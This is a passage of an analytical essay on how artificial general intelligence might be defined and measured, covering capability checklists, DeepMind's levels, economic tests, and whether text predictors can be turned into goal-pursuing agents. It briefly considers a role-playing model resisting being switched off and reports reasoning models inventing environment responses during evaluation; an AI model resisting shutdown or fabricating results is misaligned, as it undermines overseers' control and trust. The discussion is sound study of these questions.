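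Hendrycks and colleagues left out movement and touch because they wanted to measure a mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors. A system could therefore meet their definition of AGI without being able to do physical tasks such as putting out a chair. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, they dropped six physical or sensory abilities from McGrew's list of sixteen. They kept a test of how quickly a system can move a mouse pointer.

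### What the total hides

Khoja and Hiscott say in their article's subtitle that AI is "already halfway to AGI". How much that means depends on the equal weighting of abilities, which Reynolds (2025) criticises in *From Checklists to Clusters*. A system that scores 90% for speed and 0% for memory storage gets nine points from the two together, and so does a system with the scores reversed. Reynolds thinks these failures are not equivalent, because a system that retains nothing lacks something general intelligence requires.

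Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their weights are one of many reasonable choices, and warn that a system with a total of 90% could still have crippling "amnesia". They recommend publishing all ten scores, not just the total.

With $s_i$ for the share of the available points that a system earns on ability $i$, and $w_i$ for the weight of that ability, the total is

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i s_i, \qquad w_i = 0.1$$

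GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for memory storage, so its total could be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on how the ten abilities are weighted. But a system with full marks on all ten would score 100% under any weighting. The arbitrary weights are therefore a serious problem for the claim that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI, and a much smaller one for the definition itself.

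*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) looks for another way to combine the ten scores, since an ordinary average lets a strong ability make up for a missing one. One simple alternative is the geometric mean:

$$G = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{10} s_i\right)^{1/10}$$

The geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes the result zero, as it would for GPT-5. But this makes it too sensitive to very low scores. If GPT-5 had earned one of the ten points for memory storage, its ordinary average would have risen from 57% to 58%, while its geometric mean would have risen from 0 to about 49%. How much memory should count compared with reading depends on what someone wants to know about the system, and mathematics can't settle it. The same is true of the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula.

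### DeepMind's levels and profiles

A definition can also use a series of levels instead of a single threshold. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions and proposed such levels in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. Each level compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of people fluent in English.

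| Level | Required performance | Narrow example in 2023 | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
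| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

To reach a level as a *general* system, an AI must perform at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023, ChatGPT was competent at short essays and simple programming but not at most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues classed it as an "Emerging AGI". They thought "Competent AGI" was closest to what most people meant by "AGI". Definitions that seem to contradict each other can fit different levels. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI already existed fits the lowest level, and OpenAI's definition fits the "Exceptional" level.

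Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their ladder doesn't specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must master. They say only that the share should be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people are also better at some tasks than others. Without a list of tasks, two careful people could put the same model on different rungs. Aguilera Briones adds that the choice of benchmarks and any later revision remain tied to DeepMind, which also develops models that would be graded.

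Autonomy has a separate scale, which runs from no AI through "tool", "consultant", "collaborator" and "expert" to "agent". A program that spell-checks the conference invitations is a tool. A model that compares venue quotes when the organiser asks is a consultant, and a system that runs the whole conference alone is an agent. Morris and colleagues argue that greater ability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but doesn't force anyone to use them, so people could build an AGI and consult it only when they wanted advice. On this account, a system's autonomy depends largely on how people decide to use it, and its risk depends on both that decision and what the system can do.

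DeepMind researchers returned to the missing list of tasks in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation (producing text, speech or actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking)
- executive functions, which include setting goals, planning and resisting habitual responses

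The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The list overlaps with that of Hendrycks and colleagues but differs in ways that affect the result. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot under generation. They leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, although they would still measure it. A slow but otherwise perfect system would therefore lose up to ten points under Hendrycks and colleagues' test but none under theirs.

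The procedure has three steps. First, evaluators give an AI system a varied set of tasks that it cannot have seen before, and an independent party checks both the tasks and the results. Second, they give the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Third, they plot where the system falls among those people on each of ten faculties. The resulting profile has no total score, so evaluators don't have to justify how much weight each faculty gets.

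One of their benchmarks is more demanding than it sounds. They describe a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample, but few people are above the median on everything. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand ($1/2^{10}$) would be. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share is larger, though it must still be well below half. Hendrycks and colleagues' 100% is also demanding, since they say it represents mastery of everything on the list and not merely a university education. A system could fall short of either standard and still have better all-round abilities than most of the people it is compared with.

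So far the framework is mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues profile only hypothetical systems, and they report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public contest to build the evaluations. Shane Legg, who wrote the universal intelligence formula with Hutter, is a co-author of both DeepMind frameworks. He evidently sees comparison with people as compatible with his more abstract measure, which is harder to carry out.

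### Giving a machine a person's exam

Tests of human ability work partly because human abilities tend to go together. An employer who reads a well-written letter can assume that the applicant also knows how to spell. That assumption fails for GPT-4, which in Hendrycks and colleagues' grading scored all three points for writing but none for recognising letters, a test with questions such as which letter is missing from "do_r". It failed the test because language models receive text as tokens, without direct access to the letters inside them.

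A machine can also get the same score as a person for a different reason. Psychologists measure reasoning with Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models of 2025 did worse than most people when shown the puzzles as pictures. When the same puzzles were described in words, the models' scores rose by 15 to 40 points and they beat most people. An engineer also enlarged some of the ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic, and the models' performance fell sharply, though a person would hardly notice the change. These models seem to have scored lower on reasoning tests because they had trouble seeing the puzzles.

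Passing a test can also mislead. A model may have been trained on the questions or on very similar ones. Burnell and colleagues point out that if a model can search the internet, a test of historical knowledge measures how well it searches. They would still test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that this has an odd consequence, a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

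Morris and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that researchers should check whether human tests suit machines. Hendrycks and colleagues have the reasonable reply that they test dozens of narrow abilities separately, so they rely less on one skill being a sign of another. They also recommend rewording questions to catch memorised answers. These measures help a good deal but don't remove the problem, because each narrow test still covers only a sample of the ability. Psychologists have a century of evidence about what else a person's good score predicts, but Burnell and colleagues say researchers still have to establish how the ten faculties relate to AI systems' performance on real tasks.

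### From the employment test to a contract

Testing the work directly avoids that problem. Nilsson, whose proposal Muehlhauser favoured, suggested in 2005 that an "employment test" should replace the Turing test. To pass, AI programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably. It does not matter how a machine does the job or whether it could pass a memory test. There is also little danger of mistaking a trick for intelligence, as happened with chess, because a trick that does most jobs would be useful whether or not people called it intelligent.

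OpenAI's 2018 charter turns this idea into a threshold by defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages, and each would give a different date for the arrival of AGI. The charter doesn't exclude physical work, but Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include it, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. They also object that some signs of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear market price, and that a system might be able to do a job that law or custom prevents it from taking. They would count a system's ability to do the work, whether or not anyone employs it.

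Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a smaller economic test, in which an AI has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Morris and colleagues like its emphasis on a long, complicated real-world task, but worry about giving a system profit as its only goal.

For several years, the meaning of "AGI" also affected a business deal between OpenAI and Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows a provision under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The wording of OpenAI's charter was too vague to determine when that had happened. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed the year before on a financial definition, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems were *able* to generate the maximum profits owed to its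 earliest investors, about $100 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this kind of definition because a narrow product, such as the iPhone, can also be very profitable.

In October 2025 the companies added a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A joint statement in February 2026 said that the contractual definition had not changed. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The main terms now depend on dates and amounts that can be checked, and the announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison infers from the announcement that the AGI clause no longer applies. That seems right, although the companies didn't say so.

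Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. The survey that Sarma and colleagues cite asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their median answer was 2047. It asked others the same about every *occupation*, and their median answer was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. Slow adoption by employers can't explain the 69-year gap, since both questions were about what machines could do, not what anyone would use them for.

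Perhaps respondents felt there is more to a job than the tasks in its description. Or they may not have thought the questions through, in which case neither date is very reliable. Either way, a forecast for "AGI" is hard to interpret without the exact question.

### Whether goals can be left out

Most of these definitions leave out goals because their proponents want criteria that outsiders can check. Morris and colleagues follow Alan Turing in separating the question of whether a machine thinks from the question of what it can do. What a machine can do is easier to measure and matters more for its effects on the world. They therefore focus on "capabilities, not processes", so an AGI need not be conscious or understand things as people do. They allow that research into the inner workings of neural networks may one day make processes measurable too. Burnell and colleagues take the same approach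 and leave a system's tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks, for separate evaluation.

This is a good reason to leave out inner purposes, such as whether a system really wants the conference to succeed, but a weaker reason to leave out goal pursuit. An examiner can test goal pursuit by cancelling the booking for the hall and watching what the system does next. Burnell and colleagues' list includes the abilities to set and maintain goals, to plan, and to remember to do something when the time comes, and they expect to measure all of these by performance. They mainly leave the question of which goals a system would pursue if people let it for separate evaluation.

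Goal pursuit is even harder to leave out of the definitions based on work. Suleyman's test obviously requires it, and the charter's "highly autonomous" is close to an explicit requirement. Nilsson's test does not mention goals, but besides completing tasks, a conference organiser decides which one comes next, notices that a speaker never replied, and keeps working until the conference happens. If a person makes those decisions, follows up and keeps the work going while a machine does the individual tasks, the machine has made the person more productive but has not done the job.

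Some work, however, arrives as separate requests, such as documents to translate or questions to answer, and a system that only responds could do it well. How much of the economy is like this is an empirical question, and "most economically valuable work" might include more of it than one would expect. Longer projects are harder for current systems. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 could fully automate 15.8% of a set of freelance projects, the highest rate the center had measured. Even when work requires a system to pursue goals, an employer supplies them. Definitions that also require the system to formulate its own goals therefore require more than most employers do.

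Definitions based on ability can leave goals out more consistently. Hendrycks and colleagues give separate names to systems that could, for example, keep themselves running indefinitely, and note that these may arrive before or after AGI. All hundred points in their test are for responding to an examiner, so a system could earn full marks without ever starting anything on its own.

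## AGI as general-purpose text prediction

Much of an examination like Hendrycks and colleagues' consists of text followed by a space for the answer. A text predictor fills in such spaces, so a good enough one might pass while being only a text predictor. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who helped build text predictors at Google, thinks this is roughly what happened.

### From autocomplete to any task at a keyboard

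In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), Agüera y Arcas recalls working on next-word suggestions for Google's phone keyboard, starting in 2015. Everyone assumed the suggestions would stay mediocre, because predicting text properly was "AI complete", meaning that it required solving AGI. One of his examples is "In stacked pennies, the height of Mount Kilimanjaro is". Completing it requires knowing the mountain's height and a penny's thickness, then dividing one by the other. In another example, Jen has not left the house for days since her dog died, and the task is to predict what her friends decide to do. That requires guessing what they think Jen is feeling.

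An examiner could offer a language model five plausible endings for each sentence and count how often it gives the right one the highest probability. Blind guessing would score 20%. Law exams, coding tests and most aptitude tests fit this format, so the apparently narrow task of predicting the next word includes "all tasks that can be done at a keyboard". That covers any job people can do from home on a laptop, but not physical tasks such as walking a dog.

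Before 2021, researchers agreed that a real AI would predict text well, but hardly anyone expected that training an excellent predictor would produce a real AI. Agüera y Arcas changed his mind after long conversations with LaMDA, a large next-word predictor that Google built in 2021.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that language models are general in a way that earlier AI systems were not. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, could only diagnose bacterial infections and recommend treatment. In their view, even a network that learns many tasks is narrow, because engineers chose all the tasks in advance. A language model will attempt a task that someone has just made up, such as finding "equiantonyms", an invented word for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. The user describes the task or gives a few worked examples,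 and the model learns it from the prompt. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig consider this *in-context learning* the most significant of five kinds of generality. The others are breadth of topics, tasks, languages, and media such as images and sound.

In "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here", Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig acknowledged that the models of 2023 invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. They compared these models to ENIAC, completed in 1945, which was slow and unreliable but is still regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its users could program it to do different things. Later computers were faster and more reliable.

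Agüera y Arcas restated the case to Musser in September 2026. He again treated generality and level as separate dimensions, and called language an "AGI-complete" task that leads to other abilities. Human brains don't seem to work like this, since people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning aren't so cleanly divided in language models. He can concede the point about people, because he claims only that language is one route to general ability.

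Others share his view. Daily Nous's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises a Nature commentary in which two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist conclude that current systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards".

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig used ChatGPT, Bard and Claude as examples, but all three had been through post-training, so their abilities don't show what prediction achieves by itself. Learning from worked examples is better evidence, because a base model can fill in the missing last answer on a page of examples just by continuing the text.

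### Turing's teleprinter

The idea that text might be enough is much older than language models. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. He wanted the answers typed, ideally sent by teleprinter, so that tone of voice would not help the interrogator. The interrogator therefore judges the machine only by its text, and the machine is not penalized for lacking eyes or hands.

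The player in this game aims to mislead. A text predictor could still play it by predicting what a person with that aim would type next.

Success in conversation is still weak evidence of generality. Older chatbots sometimes fooled judges by changing the subject and producing a stored paragraph. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call the underlying weakness the "Chauncey Gardiner effect", after the hero of *Being There*, whom everyone takes seriously because he looks like someone they should. They want tests with unfamiliar questions and concepts, where a fluent manner does not help.

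### Predicting a product before its factors

Yudkowsky has argued that a system that learns from human writing is not necessarily limited to the abilities of the people who wrote it, because predicting a piece of text can be much harder than writing it.

Training penalises a predictor according to the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

$$\text{penalty for token } x_i = -\log_2 P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}) \text{ bits}$$

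A predictor's loss on a token is zero if it gave that token a probability of 1, and 3 bits if it gave it a probability of 1/8. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, the smaller one first. One line reads "8633, 89, 97". The writer chose 89 and 97 and multiplied them, which is easy, but the predictor reads from left to right, so it sees 8633 and has to predict the smaller factor. A predictor that considers all 21 two-digit primes equally likely has a loss of about 4.4 bits on 89, while one that can factor 8633 has a loss of zero.

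If the primes have 300 digits, a predictor that could only guess would have a log loss of almost 1,000 bits on the first factor. A computer can multiply two such primes in a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a practical amount of time. If the list gave the factors first, the predictor would only have to multiply them to predict the product.

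Yudkowsky's other examples are less artificial. The results section of a scientific paper reports an experiment's outcome, which the authors didn't have to foresee. A news story reports an event that perhaps nobody could have predicted. A predictor has only a small, fixed amount of computation per token to predict an essay that took its author days to write. Predicting a writer's mistake is also harder than making it. So the penalty keeps falling as a predictor improves, even well beyond the ability of the people who wrote the text.

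This shows that human ability is not the ceiling for the task, but not that training will bring a model close to the best possible performance. Yudkowsky said that the models of the time obviously would not learn to recover large primes from their product. Critics who accept his conclusion about the ceiling reply that people would profit from predicting lottery numbers, but that this is almost no evidence of what people can do. A model with limited computation would do better to learn regularities that take little computation to learn than to try to predict a particular writer's random slips.

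One critic imagines a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move beforehand. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption. A program that wins a third of its games has done nothing impressive, however hard the game is in principle.

The critics also object to Yudkowsky's claim that the models' task is harder than being a human. If brains learn partly by predicting their sensory input, the human task is open-ended too, since some of that input comes from particle colliders. The claim compares perfect text prediction with how well an ordinary person lives. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to rebut the idea that imitation imposes a limit, and both sides agree that it doesn't.

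It also matters how much reasoning improves prediction. Suppose that one token in a thousand requires a difficult piece of reasoning, and that a model incapable of it has a penalty 5 bits higher on each of those tokens. Learning to reason would lower the average penalty by only 0.005 bits per token. Training on trillions of tokens may well produce an improvement that small, but a model can also achieve a very low average penalty by learning stock phrases and grammar.

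A model may reason in order to predict what a person would write, or its reasoning may consist of predicting the steps a person would write down. To test this, one could ask a model directly how a news story will turn out, then ask it to continue the notes of someone working through the same question step by step. If the notes lead to better answers, part of the model's skill comes from reasoning steps it has copied from people. The model could be general either way, but in the second case its best work would depend more on what people have written down.

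### What "next-token predictor" describes

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) that next-token prediction describes the process that shaped a model, but not what the model does internally to produce its answers. He is responding to people who accept that the models perform well but deny that they are intelligent, because they are "just" next-token predictors. He compares this process to evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction. Someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about either, and a monk can choose celibacy.

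Alexander also draws a closer parallel with the brain, which, according to the theory of predictive coding, constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. Children learn addition partly because only addition reliably predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Prediction of this sort therefore can't rule out real thought in machines without also ruling it out in people.

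His example of what training can produce comes from researchers at Anthropic, who studied how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude has to track how far along the line it is. It represents this position as a point on a spiral curve in six dimensions, and compares it with the line's length by an operation like rotation. This mechanism is nothing like a table of which tokens usually follow which. A separate internal signal for each position would use up too much capacity, and a single signal that grew along the line would be too imprecise.

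The parallel with the brain is the weaker part of the essay. Gamez, in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), favours predictive theories of the brain but concedes that there is little evidence for them. Alexander's main point doesn't depend on these theories, because it requires only that many different mechanisms can perform the same training task. But this also limits what the point can establish, since the simplest keyboard predictors, which count which words follow which, perform the same task as Claude. Knowing that a system is a next-token predictor is therefore very little evidence for or against its intelligence.

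Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call a criticism *prescriptive* if it requires an AGI to be built in a certain way, and *empirical* if it predicts that a certain way of building one will fail. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks that robust AI needs machinery that manipulates explicit symbols. They reject this as a condition for counting as AGI, but think tests can decide whether systems without such machinery will work. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, rejected their claim outright and put it in a long line of premature announcements, going back to Marvin Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer.

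### Creativity, learning and the whole internet

Goertzel isn't persuaded either. He told Musser that OpenAI's Astra model lets him get more done but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. This is an odd objection to the model's generality, because a system that can do whatever an experienced AI researcher asks, only faster, is hardly narrow. His complaint is mostly about how capable the model is, and few people would meet a standard that required them to surprise an expert.

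The objection about learning, which Musser also raises, is more serious. Developers normally train a model once and then keep it fixed while people use it, and Agüera y Arcas himself lists this among the shortcomings of the standard approach. In-context learning compensates for this only within a conversation. An organiser can explain a venue's strange booking rules to a model and get sensible plans, but will have to explain them again next week unless other software has saved them. How much this matters depends on how heavily one weights memory, as with Hendrycks and colleagues' scores.

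Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the entire internet, or use huge amounts of computing power for the simplest query. It would be more compact than a human mind and would have read far less. This objection resembles Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring skills. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could call it prescriptive, since it concerns how a system gained its abilities.

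The objection has an empirical version that they can't dismiss so easily. They describe the models' range as any topic people have written about online. But if a model needs thousands of pages on a subject to become competent, it will be weak wherever people have written little, including in most new situations. Bach's complaint would then count against the models' breadth as well as their efficiency.

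### Forecasting rain and staying dry

Even perfectly accurate prediction might not amount to general intelligence in the sense of achieving many different goals. David Gamez of Middlesex University thinks it is better to measure prediction than goal achievement. He imagines two agents that both work out how to move a heavy rock 50 metres, though only one is strong enough to do it. A measure based on rewards ranks the strong agent higher, which Gamez thinks is a mistake because the agents differ in strength, not intelligence.

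Gamez (2025), in *P*, developed this idea into a universal measure. It adds up the accuracy of an agent's predictions in its normal environment and adjusts for how complex the predictions and the environment are. He tested it on an agent in a virtual maze and on one that predicted series of numbers, and showed that it is practical in small cases. The measure does not establish whether good predictors are good at anything else.

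In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen questions a view attributed there to Gamez, that an AI system's predictive ability is equivalent to its ability to achieve goals. The equivalence works when a system has one goal and its output is the prediction. For example, a program that labels photographs succeeds exactly as often as it is accurate. But the equivalence is doubtful for a system that has many goals or sets its own. If two people both foresee rain and only one takes an umbrella, a purely predictive standard would still rate them as equally intelligent. It would also count a weather-forecasting system as intelligent.

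Chen defines intelligence as the ability both to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction. To test a laundry robot, he would ask it when to hang the clothes out and when to bring them in, then check how wet they were.

A text predictor has a stronger claim to count as AGI than a weather forecaster because it can predict advice as well as rain. For example, it can predict how a sensible person would finish the sentence "It will probably rain, so you should". If it completes such sentences well for many different goals, it has at least the knowledge needed to achieve them, even though someone else has to act on that knowledge.

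However, this defence is incomplete, because an accurate predictor writes what people *would* write, which may not be what would work. If conference organisers habitually underestimate the catering bill, the most accurate continuation of an organiser's budget contains an underestimate. A better predictor would reproduce the mistake more faithfully, even if it had all the information needed to get the figure right. Even when the whole task is text, then, a more accurate prediction is not always more useful.

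### Testing prediction by itself

High scores by the latest systems don't settle the question, because those systems have been trained to do much more than predict text. The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which the player has to discover both the goal and the rules. With software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9%. These scores are strong evidence of what Astra and that software can do, but they don't show how much of the ability the model already had when it had only learned to predict text.

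A fairer experiment would compare a base model with the post-trained model made from it. Both would get the same new tasks, in text, with a few worked examples of each. If the base model did nearly as well on all kinds of tasks, the generality would have come from prediction, and post-training would mainly have made the model easier to use. If it did nearly as well on familiar tasks but much worse on strange ones, the result would seriously weaken Agüera y Arcas's case. The developers would also have to keep transcripts of existing chatbots out of the training text, because the base model might otherwise be copying a post-trained one.

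The choice of tasks matters a great deal. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) treats generality as breadth and reliability across many tasks, which an experiment like this could measure directly. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) warns against relying on a few striking results. A very capable system may fail at something obvious without lacking general intelligence, and a high IQ score doesn't guarantee ability at anything else.

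Researchers have begun to develop better ways to measure AI abilities. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes a system that rates tasks on 18 dimensions, including how much reasoning they require and how unusual they are. It uses a model's results to build a profile that predicts how the model will do on tasks it hasn't seen. The study also found that current benchmarks often measure abilities other than the intended ones. Researchers could use such profiles to check whether a base model's performance holds up as tasks become less like its training text. MIT EECS's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) reports a related test of whether a system that predicts accurately in one area understands it well enough to apply that ability in another.

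To address Chen's doubt, another variation could keep the facts the same and change the goal. A base model could read a single file about the conference and complete three plans, one for the lowest cost, one for the least travel and one for the easiest wheelchair access. Independent organisers would judge whether each plan served its goal and avoided the mistakes people usually make in such plans.

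## What separates a text predictor from an agent

A base model can write good plans for a conference, but someone else has to book the hall. Some people conclude that the model lacks something essential, because its training doesn't depend on what happens after anyone reads the text. Others think it is one small step from pursuing goals, because ordinary software can carry out what it writes. Part of the disagreement comes from using a single name, such as "GPT", for both the model and the characters that appear in its text.

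### The rule and the characters

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed calling a text predictor a *simulator*, and the people and processes in its text *simulacra*. The model is a rule for continuing text, much as physics is a rule for how the world changes. Physics applies equally to a rock and to a general planning a battle, but it does not have the general's goals. Janus thinks people who treat one answer to one prompt as a measure of what a language model can do are making the same kind of mistake as someone who blames the laws of physics for a student's wrong exam answers.

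Suppose a base model continues a story about an organiser trying to save a conference from a flood. The organiser may plan well and find another hall when the first becomes unavailable. But the model could just as easily write a rival who wants the conference to fail, or put both people in one scene. If the next chapter is about something else, both agents disappear. Janus concluded that a predictor can produce agents with any goals and any degree of competence, up to a limit set by the model's power.

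Some experienced users prefer to think of the model as an agent whose only goal is to play roles. Janus objected that such an agent should try to make its future text easier to predict and should resist being switched off. Training on prediction alone gives no reason to expect either behavior. During training, the next token the model sees comes from the human document regardless of what it guessed, so its guesses don't affect the text that follows and it has no such effects to learn from. This is a good argument about what the training encourages, though a network might still pick up unintended tendencies.

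People have also misunderstood the word "simulator". Some critics took it to mean that the model contains a running replica of the world that produced the text, and objected that a predictor need not work that way. Defenders reply that the simulation is the process of generating text, and that its "world" is only the text so far. This interpretation is hard to dispute, but it explains little about what happens inside the network. It also applies most clearly to pure predictors, and janus left the effects of post-training for later work.

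In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak reaches a similar view by considering the model's user. He compares intelligence to physical strength. Barak is much weaker than Olga Liashchuk, who can carry 300 kg for 24 metres in under 20 seconds, but with a forklift he is stronger than she is. The driver chooses where the forklift goes. In the same way, a model that can continue any text can solve problems for whoever uses it, whether that is a person or another AI system. Intelligence and agency increased together in human evolution, but on this view they need not do so in AI.

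Barak accepts that someone could build the driver from the same model, by prompting it or training it further. His case rests partly on the fact that prediction took up the vast majority of the computing power used to train the GPT models he discussed. That case gets weaker as developers devote a larger share of computing power to post-training.

### Four steps from predictor to agent

The simplest way to turn a text predictor into an agent is to feed its outputs back to it, as programs do when they generate text. Each output then determines part of the next input, so the loop meets a minimal definition of an agent, although its whole environment is the growing text.

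Next, a prompt supplies a goal. If $g$ is the text that states the goal, the predictor can serve as the policy defined earlier:

$$\pi(a_t \mid g, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t) = P(a_t \mid g, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$$

The left side is the probability that the agent takes action $a_t$, and the right side is the probability the predictor assigns to the text describing that action. The network is the same, but a pure predictor uses the stated goal as evidence about what kind of document it is continuing. If the document opens with an organiser boasting that nothing can go wrong, it may be a comedy, and the most accurate continuation may describe a disaster.

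A scaffold then connects the text to the world. Without one, a base model that has written an email to a venue will often write the venue's reply too, since replies tend to follow emails. The scaffold has to stop the model at the end of the email and wait for the real reply. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with some reasoning models, which were hard to evaluate on a block-stacking task because they frequently made up the environment's responses.

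These three changes take little engineering and don't alter the network. Post-training does alter it, by rewarding outputs that succeed instead of ones that match what a person wrote.

### Imitating, conditioning and optimising

Suppose an organiser wants a famous speaker to accept an invitation and can either phone or email. In the training data, people phone 10% of the time and email 90% of the time. Phoning succeeds 80% of the time and emailing 20%.

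A predictor that has learned these records accurately chooses A 10% of the time. It imitates people, including their preference for the worse method. If it acted on its predictions, it would succeed as often as they do:

$$0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.26$$

A better prompt might begin "How I got our keynote speaker to say yes". This *conditions* the prediction on success, so the model now predicts what people did in the cases that went well:

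$$P(A \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.26} = \frac{0.08}{0.26} \approx 0.31$$

The chance of A has tripled, but B is still more likely because most organisers sent an email, so most of the successful ones did too. A system rewarded for acceptances can instead learn to choose A every time.

| Method | Chance of choosing A | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 10% | 26% |
| Conditioning on success | 31% | 38% |
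| Tossing a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Optimising for success | 100% | 80% |

Conditioning on success does worse here than tossing a coin, because the model starts from a strong human habit and only partly corrects it.

One could correct it further by keeping only the successful attempts, training a new predictor on them, letting it act, and filtering again. If $s(a)$ is the success rate of action $a$, the policy after $k$ rounds is

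$$\pi_k(a) \propto P(a)\, s(a)^k$$

Setting $k = 0$ gives imitation, and $k = 1$ gives conditioning. The chance of A rises to 64% after two rounds and 97% after four, and it approaches 100% as $k$ grows. Reinforcement learning can produce the same series when it includes a penalty for departing from the original predictor, as it often does. If the reward is the logarithm of $s(a)$ and the penalty has weight $1/k$, the best policy is exactly $\pi_k$. Janus pointed out that AI companies were using very weak penalties, with a weight of 0.001 in one Anthropic paper. That corresponds to $k = 1000$, although in practice training stops well before the best policy.

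Optimisation is therefore partly a matter of degree, but the two kinds of training also use different information. A predictor learns which actions and results went together in the records. If only experienced organisers phone, the 80% may reflect their experience, and a beginner who copies them may do no better than with email. A system that tries both methods learns what its own calls and emails achieve. It may also discover a good action that almost never appears in the records, whereas conditioning can do little with an action whose starting probability is close to zero.

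The Decision Transformer is a predictor trained on records of actions and rewards, then given a high reward as a target. Its performance can depend heavily on those records. When researchers trained it on random movements in simulated robotics tasks, it reached only 4% of the performance it achieved when trained on expert movements. This result counts against Janus's use of the model as proof that a predictor can far exceed the behaviour it learned from.

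A prompt can still do better than 31%. Instead of asking what successful people did, it could introduce a statistician who has seen both success rates and wants the speaker to accept. In an accurate continuation, the statistician would phone. The predictor may therefore contain all the information needed to choose well, and prompts can often elicit it. But post-training can favour the better action *because* it is better, which prediction training doesn't do.

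### Google Maps and the last step

People argued about whether it was worth building AI that acts rather than only advises long before language models could plan a conference. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised the issue in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* quotes his example of Google Maps, which he considered far more intelligent than himself at planning routes. Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver is free to ignore it.

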